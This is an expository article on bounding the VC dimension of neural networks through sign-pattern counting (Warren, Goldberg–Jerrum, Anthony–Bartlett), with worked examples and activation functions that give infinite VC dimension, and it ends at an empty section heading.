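# Bounding the VC dimension of neural networks from parameter and operation counts, and what the bounds say about overfitting

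## Shattering, VC dimension and the counts that describe a network

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. A neural network with adjustable weights is such a family, since each setting of the weights gives one classifier. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which those classifiers can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The idea belongs to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a rule that fits a sample will also hold for fresh data.

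People who train networks usually come to this subject by asking whether a network with a given number of weights will overfit a given number of training examples. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) started instead from a given set of training examples and asked how large a network to fit to them. Both questions require a measure of network size. The number of weights is the obvious candidate, and much of the theory is about how well it stands in for the VC dimension.

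### Training error, test error and overfitting

Suppose that every input has a label, 0 or 1, and that labelled examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution unknown to the person training the network. The *training error* of a classifier is the fraction of the training examples it gets wrong. Its *test error* is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong. *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999), a textbook on the theory, calls these the sample error and the error. In practice, people estimate the test error on held-back examples. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the training error and the test error, and a classifier *overfits* when it does markedly worse on new data than on the training data. There is no agreed threshold for "markedly", but a classifier with 2% training error and 15% test error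 clearly overfits, while one with 30% and 31% has high error on both but does not overfit.

The gap is not much of a worry for a classifier chosen before looking at the data. Its training error behaves like the frequency of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin, where $m$ is the number of examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such frequencies, bounds the chance of a gap larger than $\epsilon$ by $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 m}$. With 10,000 examples, the chance that the training error is off by more than two percentage points is below 0.0007.

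But nobody picks a network's weights that way. The choice of classifier depends on the sample, and, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the same examples are used both to fit the classifier and to estimate its error. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 62%, and that person's perfect record is no evidence about the eleventh toss.

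To extend Hoeffding's inequality to a finite list of candidate classifiers, we can multiply its probability bound by the length of the list. This doesn't work for a network with real-valued weights, which contains infinitely many classifiers. But on any particular $m$ inputs, classifiers can differ only in the labels they assign, and there are only $2^m$ ways to label $m$ inputs. A class of classifiers may produce far fewer labelings than that.

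### Shattering, and the case of half-planes

The *growth function* $\Pi(m)$ of a class is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on any one set of $m$ inputs. A class *shatters* a set of $m$ inputs if it produces all $2^m$ possible labellings of them. The *VC dimension* $V$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

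Half-planes are a simple first example. The inputs are points in the plane, and each classifier is a line with a chosen side: points on that side or on the line get the label 1, and the others get 0. Three points that form a triangle have eight labellings. Two give all the points the same label, and the other six single out one corner, which a line can always separate from the other two. So half-planes shatter these three points, and $V$ is at least 3. They do not shatter three points in a row, because no half-plane contains both ends and misses the middle, but one shattered set of three points is enough for this bound.

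Showing that $V$ is less than 4 means ruling out every set of four points, which the textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* does in two cases. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no half-plane can label one diagonal pair 1 and the other 0, because the diagonals cross and the crossing point would have to lie on both sides of the line. Otherwise, one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge. No half-plane can label that point 0 and the corners 1, because any half-plane that contains the corners contains the whole triangle. Half-planes therefore have VC dimension 3. The chapter concludes from such examples that upper bounds on VC dimension are usually much harder to prove than lower bounds, since a lower bound needs only one shattered set and an upper bound must rule out every set of a given size.

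In $n$ dimensions the half-planes become half-spaces. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the $n$ coordinates and outputs 1 if the sum reaches some threshold. Anthony and Bartlett use linear algebra to prove that the VC dimension is $n+1$. For $n+1$ points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on), the weights and threshold can be chosen to give the weighted sum minus the threshold any value at each point, so every labelling is possible. With $n+2$ points, this difference at one of the points is always a fixed combination of the differences at the others, whatever the weights and threshold. The other points can be labelled so that every term in the combination is zero or positive. The remaining point must then be labelled 1, so the labelling that gives it 0 is impossible.

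Half-spaces in $\mathbb{R}^n$ have $n$ weights and one threshold, and their VC dimension is $n+1$, the number of adjustable parameters. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) fixes the threshold at 1, which leaves $n$ parameters and a VC dimension of $n$.

The number of parameters alone does not bound the VC dimension. Consider the classifiers that output 1 wherever $\sin(ax)$ is positive, with $a$ as the only parameter. Anthony and Bartlett show that this class shatters the points $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{m-1}$ for every $m$, because the binary digits of $a/2\pi$ can encode any list of labels. Its VC dimension is therefore infinite. A theorem that bounds $V$ by the number of parameters must also assume something about how the classifier computes its answer.

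### Sauer's lemma, and why a finite VC dimension helps

Knowing $V$ tells one more than the size of the largest shattered set. It also limits the growth function at every larger size. Sauer's lemma is the statement that a class of VC dimension $V$ satisfies

$$\Pi(m) \le \sum_{i=0}^{V} \binom{m}{i},$$

and for $m \ge V \ge 1$ the sum is at most $(em/V)^V$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Up to $m = V$ the growth function is $2^m$, doubling with each new input. Beyond that point it can grow no faster than a polynomial of degree $V$. Nothing in between is possible: a growth function either stays at $2^m$ for ever or turns polynomial.

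For half-planes an exact formula for $\Pi(m)$ exists, so one can see how much room the lemma leaves.

| Points $m$ | All labellings, $2^m$ | Labellings half-planes can produce | Limit from Sauer's lemma, $V=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 176 |
| 100 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 9,902 | 166,751 |

The limit at 100 points is about seventeen times too high, which hardly matters next to $10^{30}$.

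To prove the bound, take $m$ points, set one aside, and count the labellings that the class produces on the remaining $m-1$. Putting the point back adds one labelling for each labelling of the $m-1$ points that allows both labels for it. The labellings that allow both form a class with VC dimension at most $V-1$, because if that class shattered $V$ points, the original class would shatter those points plus the one set aside, which is impossible for a class of VC dimension $V$. So the limit for $(m, V)$ is the limit for $(m-1, V)$ plus the limit for $(m-1, V-1)$. This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, and it yields the sum of binomial coefficients.

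The lemma makes the repair that failed for infinite classes work. The proof uses a second sample, as large as the training sample and from the same distribution. If some classifier's training error is far from its test error, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ too. It is therefore enough to consider how the classifiers label these $2m$ inputs, and there are at most $\Pi(2m)$ such labellings. When examples are swapped at random between the two samples, the chance that a given labelling has many more errors in one sample than in the other shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. Multiplying this chance by the number of labellings bounds the chance that it happens for any of them. If $V$ is finite, the number of labellings grows at most polynomially in $m$, so the product still shrinks to zero. Once $m$ is large enough compared with $V$ (the sample-size formulas give the required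 size), it is very likely that *every* classifier in the class has a training error close to its test error. This includes the classifier that training selected, whatever the training method and the distribution.

The argument fails if the class shatters sets of every size, and no better argument can replace it. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that, apart from trivial classes and under some technical conditions, a class is learnable from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose a huge set that the class shatters is labeled by coin tosses. Some classifier in the class fits those labels perfectly, but the training examples carry no information about the other labels, so the learner can only guess them.

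That statement is about the worst distribution, though, and real data are not coin tosses. A small $V$ guarantees a small gap. Practitioners tend to take a large $V$ as showing that the network will overfit, but it only removes the guarantee.

### What a network is, and how to count it

A *feed-forward network* consists of units with one-way connections between them and no loops. Each unit takes the numbers that arrive along its incoming connections, multiplies each by the weight of that connection, adds them up, adds a constant of its own (the *bias*), and applies an *activation function* to the result. Without the activation function extra layers would gain nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Three activation functions matter here:

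- The *threshold* function gives 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit is a half-space classifier.
- The *ReLU*, or rectified linear unit, gives the larger of 0 and the sum. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, describe it as the most common choice in practice.
- The *sigmoid* is a smooth step, $1/(1+e^{-a})$ for a sum $a$, which climbs from 0 to 1.

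The threshold and the ReLU are *piecewise polynomial*, meaning they consist of finitely many polynomial pieces, which are constants for the threshold and straight lines for the ReLU. The sigmoid contains an exponential and is not piecewise polynomial, which makes the VC dimension of sigmoid networks much harder to bound.

A ReLU network outputs a real number, but shattering is defined for labels. The usual solution is to threshold the output, so that a positive number counts as yes and anything else as no. Thresholding discards the output's distance from zero, so two settings of the weights that give the same labels count as one, even if their outputs differ in size. The *pseudodimension*, a close relative of the VC dimension for real outputs, replaces the single cut-off at zero with a separate cut-off for each input.

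Three counts describe a network's size. $W$ is the number of parameters, counting both weights and biases. $U$ is the number of units, including the output unit but not the inputs, which compute nothing. $L$ is the number of layers of units, again excluding the inputs.

The example that will serve throughout has 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units that each receive all the inputs, and one threshold unit that receives the outputs of those 100. An image of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 numbers in it, so one can think of a network that answers whether a picture shows, say, a handwritten 3. Each ReLU unit has 784 weights and a bias, 785 parameters in all, which comes to 78,500 for the hundred. The output unit has 100 weights and a bias. Hence

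$$W = 100 \times 785 + 101 = 78{,}601, \qquad U = 101, \qquad L = 2.$$

The first layer contains 99.9% of the parameters, and each further ReLU unit would add 786. A fourth count is the number $t$ of arithmetic operations needed to compute the output for one input. Here $t$ is roughly $2W$, because each weight takes one multiplication and one addition.

The VC dimension $V$ is a property of the architecture with all its possible weights. Training only moves the network between classifiers in this class, so neither training nor the data can change $V$. A single threshold unit on the same 784 inputs has $V = 785$ exactly. For the network with 78,601 parameters, no such simple formula is available, so we have to use bounds.

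### From the Moscow papers to networks

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Bottou (2013) points out in *In hindsight* that the three-page 1968 note was already motivated by the design of learning algorithms. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the combinatorial lemma in 1972. Sauer, who got the problem from Paul Erdős, proved the best possible bound, while the exponent in the 1971 version is one too large. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues connected the theory with the study of learning in computer science.

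Baum and Haussler extended it to networks of threshold units in the same year, with a bound of the order of $W$ times the logarithm of the number of units. (Anthony and Bartlett trace the result back to Thomas Cover in 1968.) They used Sauer's lemma to bound the number of patterns of 0s and 1s that each unit can produce on $m$ inputs, then multiplied these bounds to get one for the whole network. The method does not extend directly to ReLU or sigmoid units, because such a unit can output infinitely many different values on a single input as its weights vary. There is no finite number of patterns to multiply, so one has to count regions in the space of weight settings instead.

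## Bounding the VC dimension by counting sign patterns of polynomials

A threshold unit with a single input $x$, a weight $w$ and a threshold $\theta$ outputs 1 when $wx - \theta \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. If we fix $x$ and vary $w$ and $\theta$, each pair $(w, \theta)$ is a point in a plane, and the equation $wx - \theta = 0$ describes a line through the origin of that plane. The unit outputs 1 for pairs on one side of the line and 0 for pairs on the other.

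Three different inputs give three such lines, which cut the plane into six wedges. Inside a wedge all settings produce the same three labels, because a label can change only where the setting crosses a line. So the unit can label three inputs in only six of the eight possible ways, and it shatters no set of three. (Settings that lie exactly on a line add nothing, since lowering $\theta$ slightly moves them into a wedge with the same labels.)

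The upper bounds on VC dimension in the following sections all rely on treating the inputs as constants and the parameters as variables. Each labelling the network can produce then occupies one or more regions of the $W$-dimensional parameter space, so the number of labellings is at most the number of regions.

For a threshold unit with $n$ inputs, the boundaries are hyperplanes, and the regions can be counted exactly. Anthony and Bartlett show that $m$ input points in general position cut the parameter space into $2\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{m-1}{k}$ regions, using an argument they trace to Ludwig Schläfli in the nineteenth century. With $n = 2$ and $m = 100$, this gives the 9,902 labellings by half-planes in the table above.

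A network with two or more layers multiplies weights from one layer by weights from another, so its boundaries are curved. We need to count the regions that curved surfaces can cut out.

### Warren's theorem

Suppose we have $N$ polynomials in $W$ variables. At any setting of the variables, each polynomial is positive, negative or zero, and the list of these signs is the *sign pattern* at that setting. The surfaces where some polynomial is zero divide the rest of the space into connected regions. The signs can't change within a region, so the number of regions is an upper bound on the number of sign patterns without zeros. There can be more regions than patterns because two regions may share a pattern. For example, $x^2 - 1$ divides the line into three regions but has only two non-zero signs.

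We can count the regions that straight lines make in a plane by adding the lines one at a time. A new line that crosses $k$ earlier ones is cut into $k + 1$ pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, $N$ lines make $1 + N + \binom{N}{2}$ regions. For 100 lines, that is 5,051 regions, compared with $2^{100}$ conceivable sign patterns.

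A similar argument works for curved surfaces in $W$ dimensions. The earlier surfaces cut each new surface into pieces, and each piece splits at most one region in two. Counting the pieces is the same problem in one dimension less, and repeating this step leads down to the points where $W$ surfaces meet. By Bézout's theorem, $W$ polynomials of degree $D$ whose zero sets intersect transversally have at most $D^W$ common zeros. There are $\binom{N}{W} \le (eN/W)^W$ ways to choose the $W$ surfaces, which suggests a total of about $(eDN/W)^W$ regions.

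The sketch skips over some complications. Surfaces can touch instead of crossing, for example, and a closed surface can make a region without meeting any other surface. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, proved a bound of the expected form. If $N \ge W$ and all the polynomials have degree at most $D \ge 1$, the number of sign patterns without zeros is at most

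$$\left(\frac{4eDN}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

For 100 lines in the plane the bound is about 296,000, nearly sixty times the true number, but it still grows only as $N^2$. Warren was studying how well families of functions can approximate other functions, and his theorem is still used for this. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) uses it to prove limits on what networks of a given size can approximate.

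For classifiers we also have to count the patterns that contain zeros. Consider the rule that labels $x$ with 1 exactly when $x = a$, where $a$ is the parameter. The labelling that gives 1 to the input 5 and 0 to every other input occurs only at $a = 5$, which is a boundary point and not a region. *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) handles such patterns by replacing each polynomial $p$ with the pair $p + \varepsilon$ and $p - \varepsilon$. There are finitely many sign patterns, so we can pick one parameter setting for each and choose $\varepsilon > 0$ smaller than every non-zero value of $|p|$ at those settings. At each setting, both members of the pair are positive if $p$ is positive, both are negative if $p$ is negative, and they have opposite signs if $p$ is zero. The $2N$ new polynomials are therefore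 never zero at the chosen settings, and their signs distinguish the original patterns. Applying Warren's theorem with $2N$ in place of $N$ bounds the number of sign patterns, including those with zeros, by $(8eDN/W)^W$.

### Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem

Suppose that a classifier with $W$ real parameters decides its label by a formula that joins polynomial equalities and inequalities with *and*, *or* and *not*. The formula contains $s$ distinct polynomials in the inputs and parameters, each of degree at most $D$. Goldberg and Jerrum's Theorem 2.2 states that the VC dimension of the class is at most

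$$V \le 2W \log_2(8eDs).$$

The formula can be as long as we like, since only the number of distinct polynomials matters.

The proof starts with a set of $V$ inputs that the class shatters. Substituting each input into the $s$ polynomials turns its coordinates into constants and leaves only the $W$ parameters as variables. This gives at most $Vs$ polynomials in $W$ variables, each of degree at most $D$.

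If two settings of the parameters give the same sign pattern on this list, then every equality and inequality has the same truth value at both, for each of the $V$ inputs. The formula then has the same value too, so the two settings produce the same labelling. There are therefore at least as many sign patterns as labellings. Since the class shatters the inputs, there are $2^V$ labellings, and Warren's theorem with zeros gives

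$$2^V \le \left(\frac{8eDVs}{W}\right)^{W}.$$

(Warren's theorem requires $Vs \ge W$. If $Vs$ is smaller than $W$, so is $V$, and there is nothing to prove.)

$V$ appears on both sides, in the exponent on the left and in the base on the right. Taking logarithms separates the two roles:

$$V \le W\log_2(8eDs) + W\log_2(V/W).$$

If $V/W$ is at most $8eDs$, the second term on the right is no larger than the first, so $V \le 2W\log_2(8eDs)$, as the theorem states. If $V/W$ is larger than $8eDs$, the second term is larger, so $V < 2W\log_2(V/W)$. A number $r$ satisfies $r < 2\log_2 r$ only if it lies between 2 and 4, but here $V/W$ would exceed 21, since $8eDs$ is at least 21. The second case therefore cannot occur, which completes the proof.

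Anthony and Bartlett's version, their Theorem 8.3, is a little sharper:

$$V \le 2W\log_2(12Ds).$$

They build the formula from tests of the form $p \ge 0$. A strict inequality $p > 0$ also takes one test, because it is the negation of $-p \ge 0$, but an equality takes two. Because each test has only two outcomes, they can shift the surfaces directly instead of doubling their number, and they bound the growth function by $2(2eDms/W)^W$. They also avoid the two cases by replacing the logarithm of $m$ with one of its tangent lines, which is never below it. This gives a constant of $8/\ln 2 \approx 11.5$, which they round up to 12. Lowering the constant from $8e \approx 21.7$ to 12 reduces the bound on the VC dimension by less than two per parameter.

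Anthony and Bartlett also count the degree in the parameters alone, whereas Goldberg and Jerrum count it in the inputs and parameters together. For example, the rule that labels $x$ with 1 when $ax^{100} \ge b$ has degree 101 if we count $x$ as a variable and degree 1 if we don't. Goldberg and Jerrum's proof also needs only the degree in the parameters, because it turns the inputs into constants before counting sign patterns.

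A single threshold unit with 784 inputs has 785 parameters and one polynomial of degree 1, so Theorem 8.3 gives $V \le 2 \times 785 \times \log_2 12 \approx 5{,}628$. The true VC dimension is 785, which makes the bound about seven times too high even in the simplest case.

### A network with four weights

Bartlett and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a ReLU network becomes a formula. It has one real input $x$, two ReLU units, four weights and no biases:

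$$y = w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + w_4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x),$$

and it labels $x$ with 1 if $y > 0$. The value of $y$ depends on which of the ReLU units are active, meaning that they receive a positive number. Five polynomials cover all the possibilities:

| Polynomial | What its sign decides | Degree in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1x$ | whether the first unit is active | 1 |
| $w_2x$ | whether the second unit is active | 1 |
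| $w_3w_1x$ | the label, if only the first unit is active | 2 |
| $w_4w_2x$ | the label, if only the second unit is active | 2 |
| $w_3w_1x + w_4w_2x$ | the label, if both are active | 2 |

If neither unit is active, $y$ is zero and the label is 0. The classifier is then a formula of the required kind. The label is 1 if only the first unit is active and $w_3w_1x > 0$, if only the second is active and $w_4w_2x > 0$, or if both are active and $w_3w_1x + w_4w_2x > 0$.

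With $W = 4$, $s = 5$ and $D = 2$, Theorem 8.3 gives

$$V \le 2 \times 4 \times \log_2(12 \times 2 \times 5) = 8\log_2 120 \approx 55.3,$$

so the network shatters no set of 56 inputs. Some of this comes from the convenience of a closed formula. If we put the numbers straight into the growth function bound and look for the first $m$ at which it falls below $2^m$, we get $V \le 36$.

The true VC dimension is 2. For positive $x$, each term of $y$ is $x$ times a number that depends only on the weights, so all positive inputs get the same label. The same holds for negative $x$ with different numbers, so all negative inputs also share a label, and $x = 0$ always gets 0. A shattered set can therefore contain at most one positive and one negative input. The network does shatter $\{-1, 1\}$. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones,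 and choosing the signs of $w_3$ and $w_4$ then gives any of the four labellings.

The bound is so far off because Warren's theorem allows for every new input adding five new surfaces, whereas here new inputs add none. The polynomial $w_1x$ vanishes where $w_1 = 0$ for every non-zero $x$, and the other four behave in the same way. Ten non-zero inputs therefore produce fifty polynomials that vanish on the same surfaces as the first five. These have just 24 sign patterns without zeros, while the growth function bound for ten inputs is nearly 700 million.

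### Why the number of polynomials matters so little

Taking logarithms of $2^V \le (8eDVs/W)^W$ turns the number of parameters $W$ into a multiplier and leaves the number of polynomials $s$ and their degree $D$ inside the logarithm. Doubling $W$ doubles the bound on $V$, while doubling $s$ or $D$ adds $2W$ to it, however large they already are.

A classifier with one parameter shows where this comes from. Substituting $V$ inputs gives $Vs$ polynomials in the parameter, each with at most $D$ roots. These roots cut the line into at most $DVs + 1$ intervals. Shattering the inputs requires a different parameter setting for each of the $2^V$ labelings, so $V$ can be at most about the logarithm of the number of intervals. Each further parameter adds a dimension and multiplies the possible number of regions by a factor of roughly the same size, so a parameter can carry $\log_2(Ds)$ bits of information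 about the labels, up to a constant factor.

For the network with 784 inputs, 100 ReLU units and one threshold output, the logarithm is what makes the theorem usable at all. Write out its formula as we did for the four-weight network. There are 100 polynomials of degree 1 that decide which ReLU units are active. For each of the $2^{100}$ possible sets of active units there is another polynomial, of degree 2, for the final sum. So $s$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and yet

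$$V \le 2 \times 78{,}601 \times \log_2(24s) \approx 16.4 \text{ million}.$$

This is 209 times the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues use the same construction for ReLU networks of any depth. The number of polynomials is exponential in the number of units $U$, so its logarithm is proportional to $U$, and the bound is of order $WU$. The number of arithmetic operations limits both $s$ and $D$, so nobody has to write out the formula each time. The operation-count theorem is based on this. Applying Warren's theorem one layer at a time gives a much lower figure for this network.

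No proof can remove the logarithm in general, because Goldberg and Jerrum construct, for any $W$ and $s$ and any $D \ge 2$, a class whose VC dimension is at least a constant times $W\log(Ds)$. The idea is easiest to see with one parameter and polynomials of degree 1. A *de Bruijn word* is a string of 0s and 1s in which every possible block of some fixed length occurs exactly once. For example, 00110 contains each block of length 2 once, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10. The parameter $a$ sets the word's position on the number line, and each input is labeled with the digit at its location. As $a$ varies, the inputs 1 and 2 receive every pair of labels. The formula needs one equality, $x = a + i$, for each position $i$ that holds a 1.

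The same trick with blocks of length 10 shatters ten inputs with 512 equalities and a single parameter. Theorem 2.2 limits the VC dimension of this class to 26. So a bound that depends only on $W$, $s$ and $D$ can't be much better than this one. The four-weight network's VC dimension is far below its bound because of the network's structure, which these three numbers don't capture.

### Other ways of counting the regions

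Shai Ben-David and Michael Lindenbaum found the technique independently and presented it at the same 1993 conference as Goldberg and Jerrum. Computer vision motivated their work. In *Localization vs. Identification of Semi-Algebraic Sets*, Ben-David and Lindenbaum (1998) asked whether it takes fewer examples to find the position of a known object than to identify an unknown one. For a known shape, the parameters are those of the transformation that moves it. A shift in the plane has two, and a general affine map, which may also rotate, stretch and shear the shape, has six. Each point in the picture corresponds to the set of transformations that make the moved shape cover that point. The boundaries of these sets divide the space of transformations into regions.

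Suppose that 100 polynomial inequalities of degree 4 define the shape. The inequality for affine maps then limits the VC dimension to at most 90, while the class of all plane shapes that 100 such inequalities can define has VC dimension at least 750. Locating a known shape therefore needs far fewer examples in the worst case than learning an unknown one, because a complicated shape increases $s$ and $D$ but not the number of unknown parameters.

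They counted regions with a 1964 theorem by John Milnor instead of Warren's, applying it to the product of all the polynomials. The product's degree is the sum of the separate degrees, so the count is roughly $(DN)^W$, without Warren's division by $W$. The missing division hardly matters for six parameters, but for a network with thousands of weights it adds a term of order $W\log W$ to the bound. According to Anthony and Bartlett, Goldberg and Jerrum also started from Milnor's theorem in an early version of their paper and later switched to Warren's. Sharper counts exist for special cases, and *An Improved Bound on the VC-Dimension of Neural Networks* uses one by J. Maurice Rojas to improve on Goldberg and Jerrum's bound for polynomial activation functions.

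Goldberg and Jerrum also extend their theorem to tests that contain quantifiers, such as "there is a point within distance $r$ of $x$ that the classifier accepts". An algebraic procedure first removes the quantifier, which produces many more polynomials of higher degree. The VC bound depends only on the logarithm of their number and degree, so it grows much less than they do. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) uses this method to study learning when people change their own data in response to the classifier.

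A more recent approach avoids regions altogether. Pardo and Sebastián (2025), in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*, work over algebraically closed fields such as the complex numbers, where the tests are polynomial equations. Instead of connected regions they count the non-empty combinations of true and false equations, using a measure of algebraic complexity that Joos Heintz introduced in 1983, the *Erzeugungsgrad* or generation degree. If $g$ is this degree for the family of classifiers and $\delta$ is the degree of the set $\Omega$ of allowed parameter settings, their result rearranges to

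$$V \le \dim(\Omega)\,(\log_2 V + 1 + \log_2 g) + \log_2 \delta.$$

This has the same form as the inequality in Goldberg and Jerrum's proof, with $\dim(\Omega)$ in place of $W$. If the weights must satisfy equations, the dimension of the allowed set can be smaller than the number of weights, and the bound falls accordingly, apart from the term in $\delta$. The result covers networks with rational activation functions, which are quotients of two polynomials. It doesn't cover ReLU or threshold units, because these depend on whether a number is positive, and the complex numbers have no such order.

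## Bounding the VC dimension from the number of arithmetic operations

Applying the sign-pattern theorem to a classifier requires writing the classifier as a formula and finding the number $s$ of polynomials in it and their degree $D$. This is easy for a network with four weights but tedious for most others. A program that evaluates the network contains the same information, and anyone who uses the network already has one. Goldberg and Jerrum proved that the VC dimension is at most a constant times the number of parameters times the number of steps in the program's longest run.

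The number of steps is needed because, as the sine class showed, the number of parameters alone gives no bound.

### Few parameters and infinite VC dimension

The sine class labels a number $x$ with 1 when $\sin(ax) \ge 0$. To prove that it shatters the inputs $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{m-1}$ for every $m$, choose any labels for them. Let $b_i$ be 0 if the $i$th input should get the label 1, and let $b_i$ be 1 if it should get the label 0. Now put these digits after a binary point, followed by one more 1, and set

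$$c = 0.b_1b_2\ldots b_m1 \text{ (in binary)}, \qquad a = 2\pi c.$$

Multiplying $c$ by the $i$th input, $2^{i-1}$, moves the binary point $i-1$ places to the right, so the fractional part of the product starts with the digit $b_i$. The extra 1 at the end of $c$ keeps this fractional part from being exactly 0 or ½, so it lies between 0 and ½ when $b_i = 0$ and between ½ and 1 when $b_i = 1$. The sine of $2\pi$ times a number depends only on the number's fractional part, and is positive in the first case and negative in the second. Every input therefore gets the label we chose for it.

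For example, suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 4 should get the labels 1, 0 and 1. The digits are 0, 1, 0, so $c$ is 0.0101 in binary, or 5/16, and $a \approx 1.963$. The three sines are 0.92, −0.71 and 1.00.

Powers of two make the proof easy, but other inputs work too. Sontag, in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, pointed out that a sine unit can produce every labelling of any inputs that are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with whole-number coefficients is zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Numbers drawn at random from an interval have this property with probability 1. However, a sine unit cannot produce every labelling of some sets. For example, the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 cannot get the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, because the first three labels force $a$ to lie between $-\pi/2$ and $-\pi/3$ (up to a multiple of $2\pi$), where $\sin(4a)$ is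 positive.

The construction stores one label in each binary digit of $a$, so it needs a parameter with unlimited precision. If each of $W$ parameters has $b$ binary digits, there are at most $2^{Wb}$ classifiers, so the VC dimension is at most $Wb$. With a 32-bit parameter, the sine class therefore shatters at most 32 inputs. Goldberg and Jerrum mention this bound but find it unenlightening because it depends on how the numbers are stored and not on what the classifier computes.

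Restricting the inputs to whole numbers up to $N$ also makes the VC dimension finite. For a whole number $x$, $\sin(ax)$ is a polynomial of degree $x$ in $\sin a$ and $\cos a$, so we can treat $\sin a$ and $\cos a$ as two parameters and apply the sign-pattern theorem, which gives $V \le 4\log_2(12N)$. For $N = 1{,}000$ this bound is 54, and $V$ is at least 10 because $\sin(ax)$ can shatter the powers of two up to 512. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, extend this to networks with a layer of sine units. They show that, for bounded whole-number inputs, the counterpart of the VC dimension for more than two labels grows no faster than the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Their task was to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$, which a sine network with two hidden units can do exactly for any fixed $m$. A ReLU network needs at least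 $(m-p)/(p+2)$ hidden units. In their experiments, sine networks consistently did better on new examples than ReLU networks of the same size, despite having infinite VC dimension on unrestricted inputs.

### Activation functions that look harmless

Few people would expect a sigmoid network to behave like a sine wave, but a very small change to the sigmoid is enough. Anthony and Bartlett (Theorem 7.1) use the activation function

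$$s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} + c\,u^3e^{-u^2}\sin u,$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. Like the sigmoid, $s$ rises from 0 to 1, has derivatives of every order, and bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. With $c = 0.05$ the two functions never differ by more than 0.02. Yet a network with one real input, two units of this kind and a threshold output has infinite VC dimension.

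To see this, give the two units the weights $a$ and $-a$, add their outputs and subtract 1. The sigmoid parts cancel, since $1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $1/(1+e^{u})$ add up to 1. The extra term has the same value at $u$ and $-u$, so it doubles:

$$s(ax) + s(-ax) - 1 = 2c\,(ax)^3e^{-a^2x^2}\sin(ax).$$

For positive $a$ and $x$, everything in front of the sine is positive, so the network gives the same labels as the sine class.

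Shattering ten inputs in this way requires extreme precision, because the largest input has to be 512 and the number whose sign decides its label can be as small as $10^{-4{,}490{,}000}$.

Anthony and Bartlett credit the first example of a well-behaved activation with infinite VC dimension to a 1992 paper by Eduardo Sontag. A network with two of his units can label any finite set of points on the line in any way, and the parameters that do it are easy to find. Sontag had earlier announced an analytic sigmoid (one that equals a power series near every point) for which a single hidden unit is enough. He thought it was only of theoretical interest because it has no reasonable finite implementation.

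The recent examples are much more explicit. An activation function is *superexpressive* if a network of fixed size that uses it can approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes, with only the weights depending on the function and the accuracy. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, achieve this with the activation

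$$\sigma(u) = \begin{cases} 2^u - 1 & \text{if } u < 0, \\ \lfloor u \rfloor & \text{if } u \ge 0,\end{cases}$$

where $\lfloor u \rfloor$ is $u$ rounded down to a whole number. For $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, their network has $n + 3$ hidden units and $2n + 8$ parameters. With 784 inputs that makes 1,576 parameters, a fiftieth of the number in the running example, and the VC dimension is infinite. The proof is short. Given any finite set of inputs and any labels for them, some continuous function equals 1 at the inputs labelled 1 and −1 at the others. A network that stays within ½ of this function has the right sign at every one of them.

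The network stores the function's values as the digits of one very large whole number and uses the input to compute which digit to read. Cheng and colleagues tested a related network on functions of two and three variables, and the stored number had about ten million binary digits.

Infinite VC dimension does not require jumps like those in rounding down. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (2026) gives a bounded activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, and with which networks of every width and depth have infinite pseudodimension. The function's periodic part makes this possible, because a larger weight on the input of a periodic unit fits more waves into the same interval without adding units. With ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units (tanh is a rescaled sigmoid), the architecture limits the number of oscillations along a line, whatever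 the weights. According to *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026), Dmitry Yarotsky proved in 2021 that most activation functions in practical use are not superexpressive.

### The operation-count theorem

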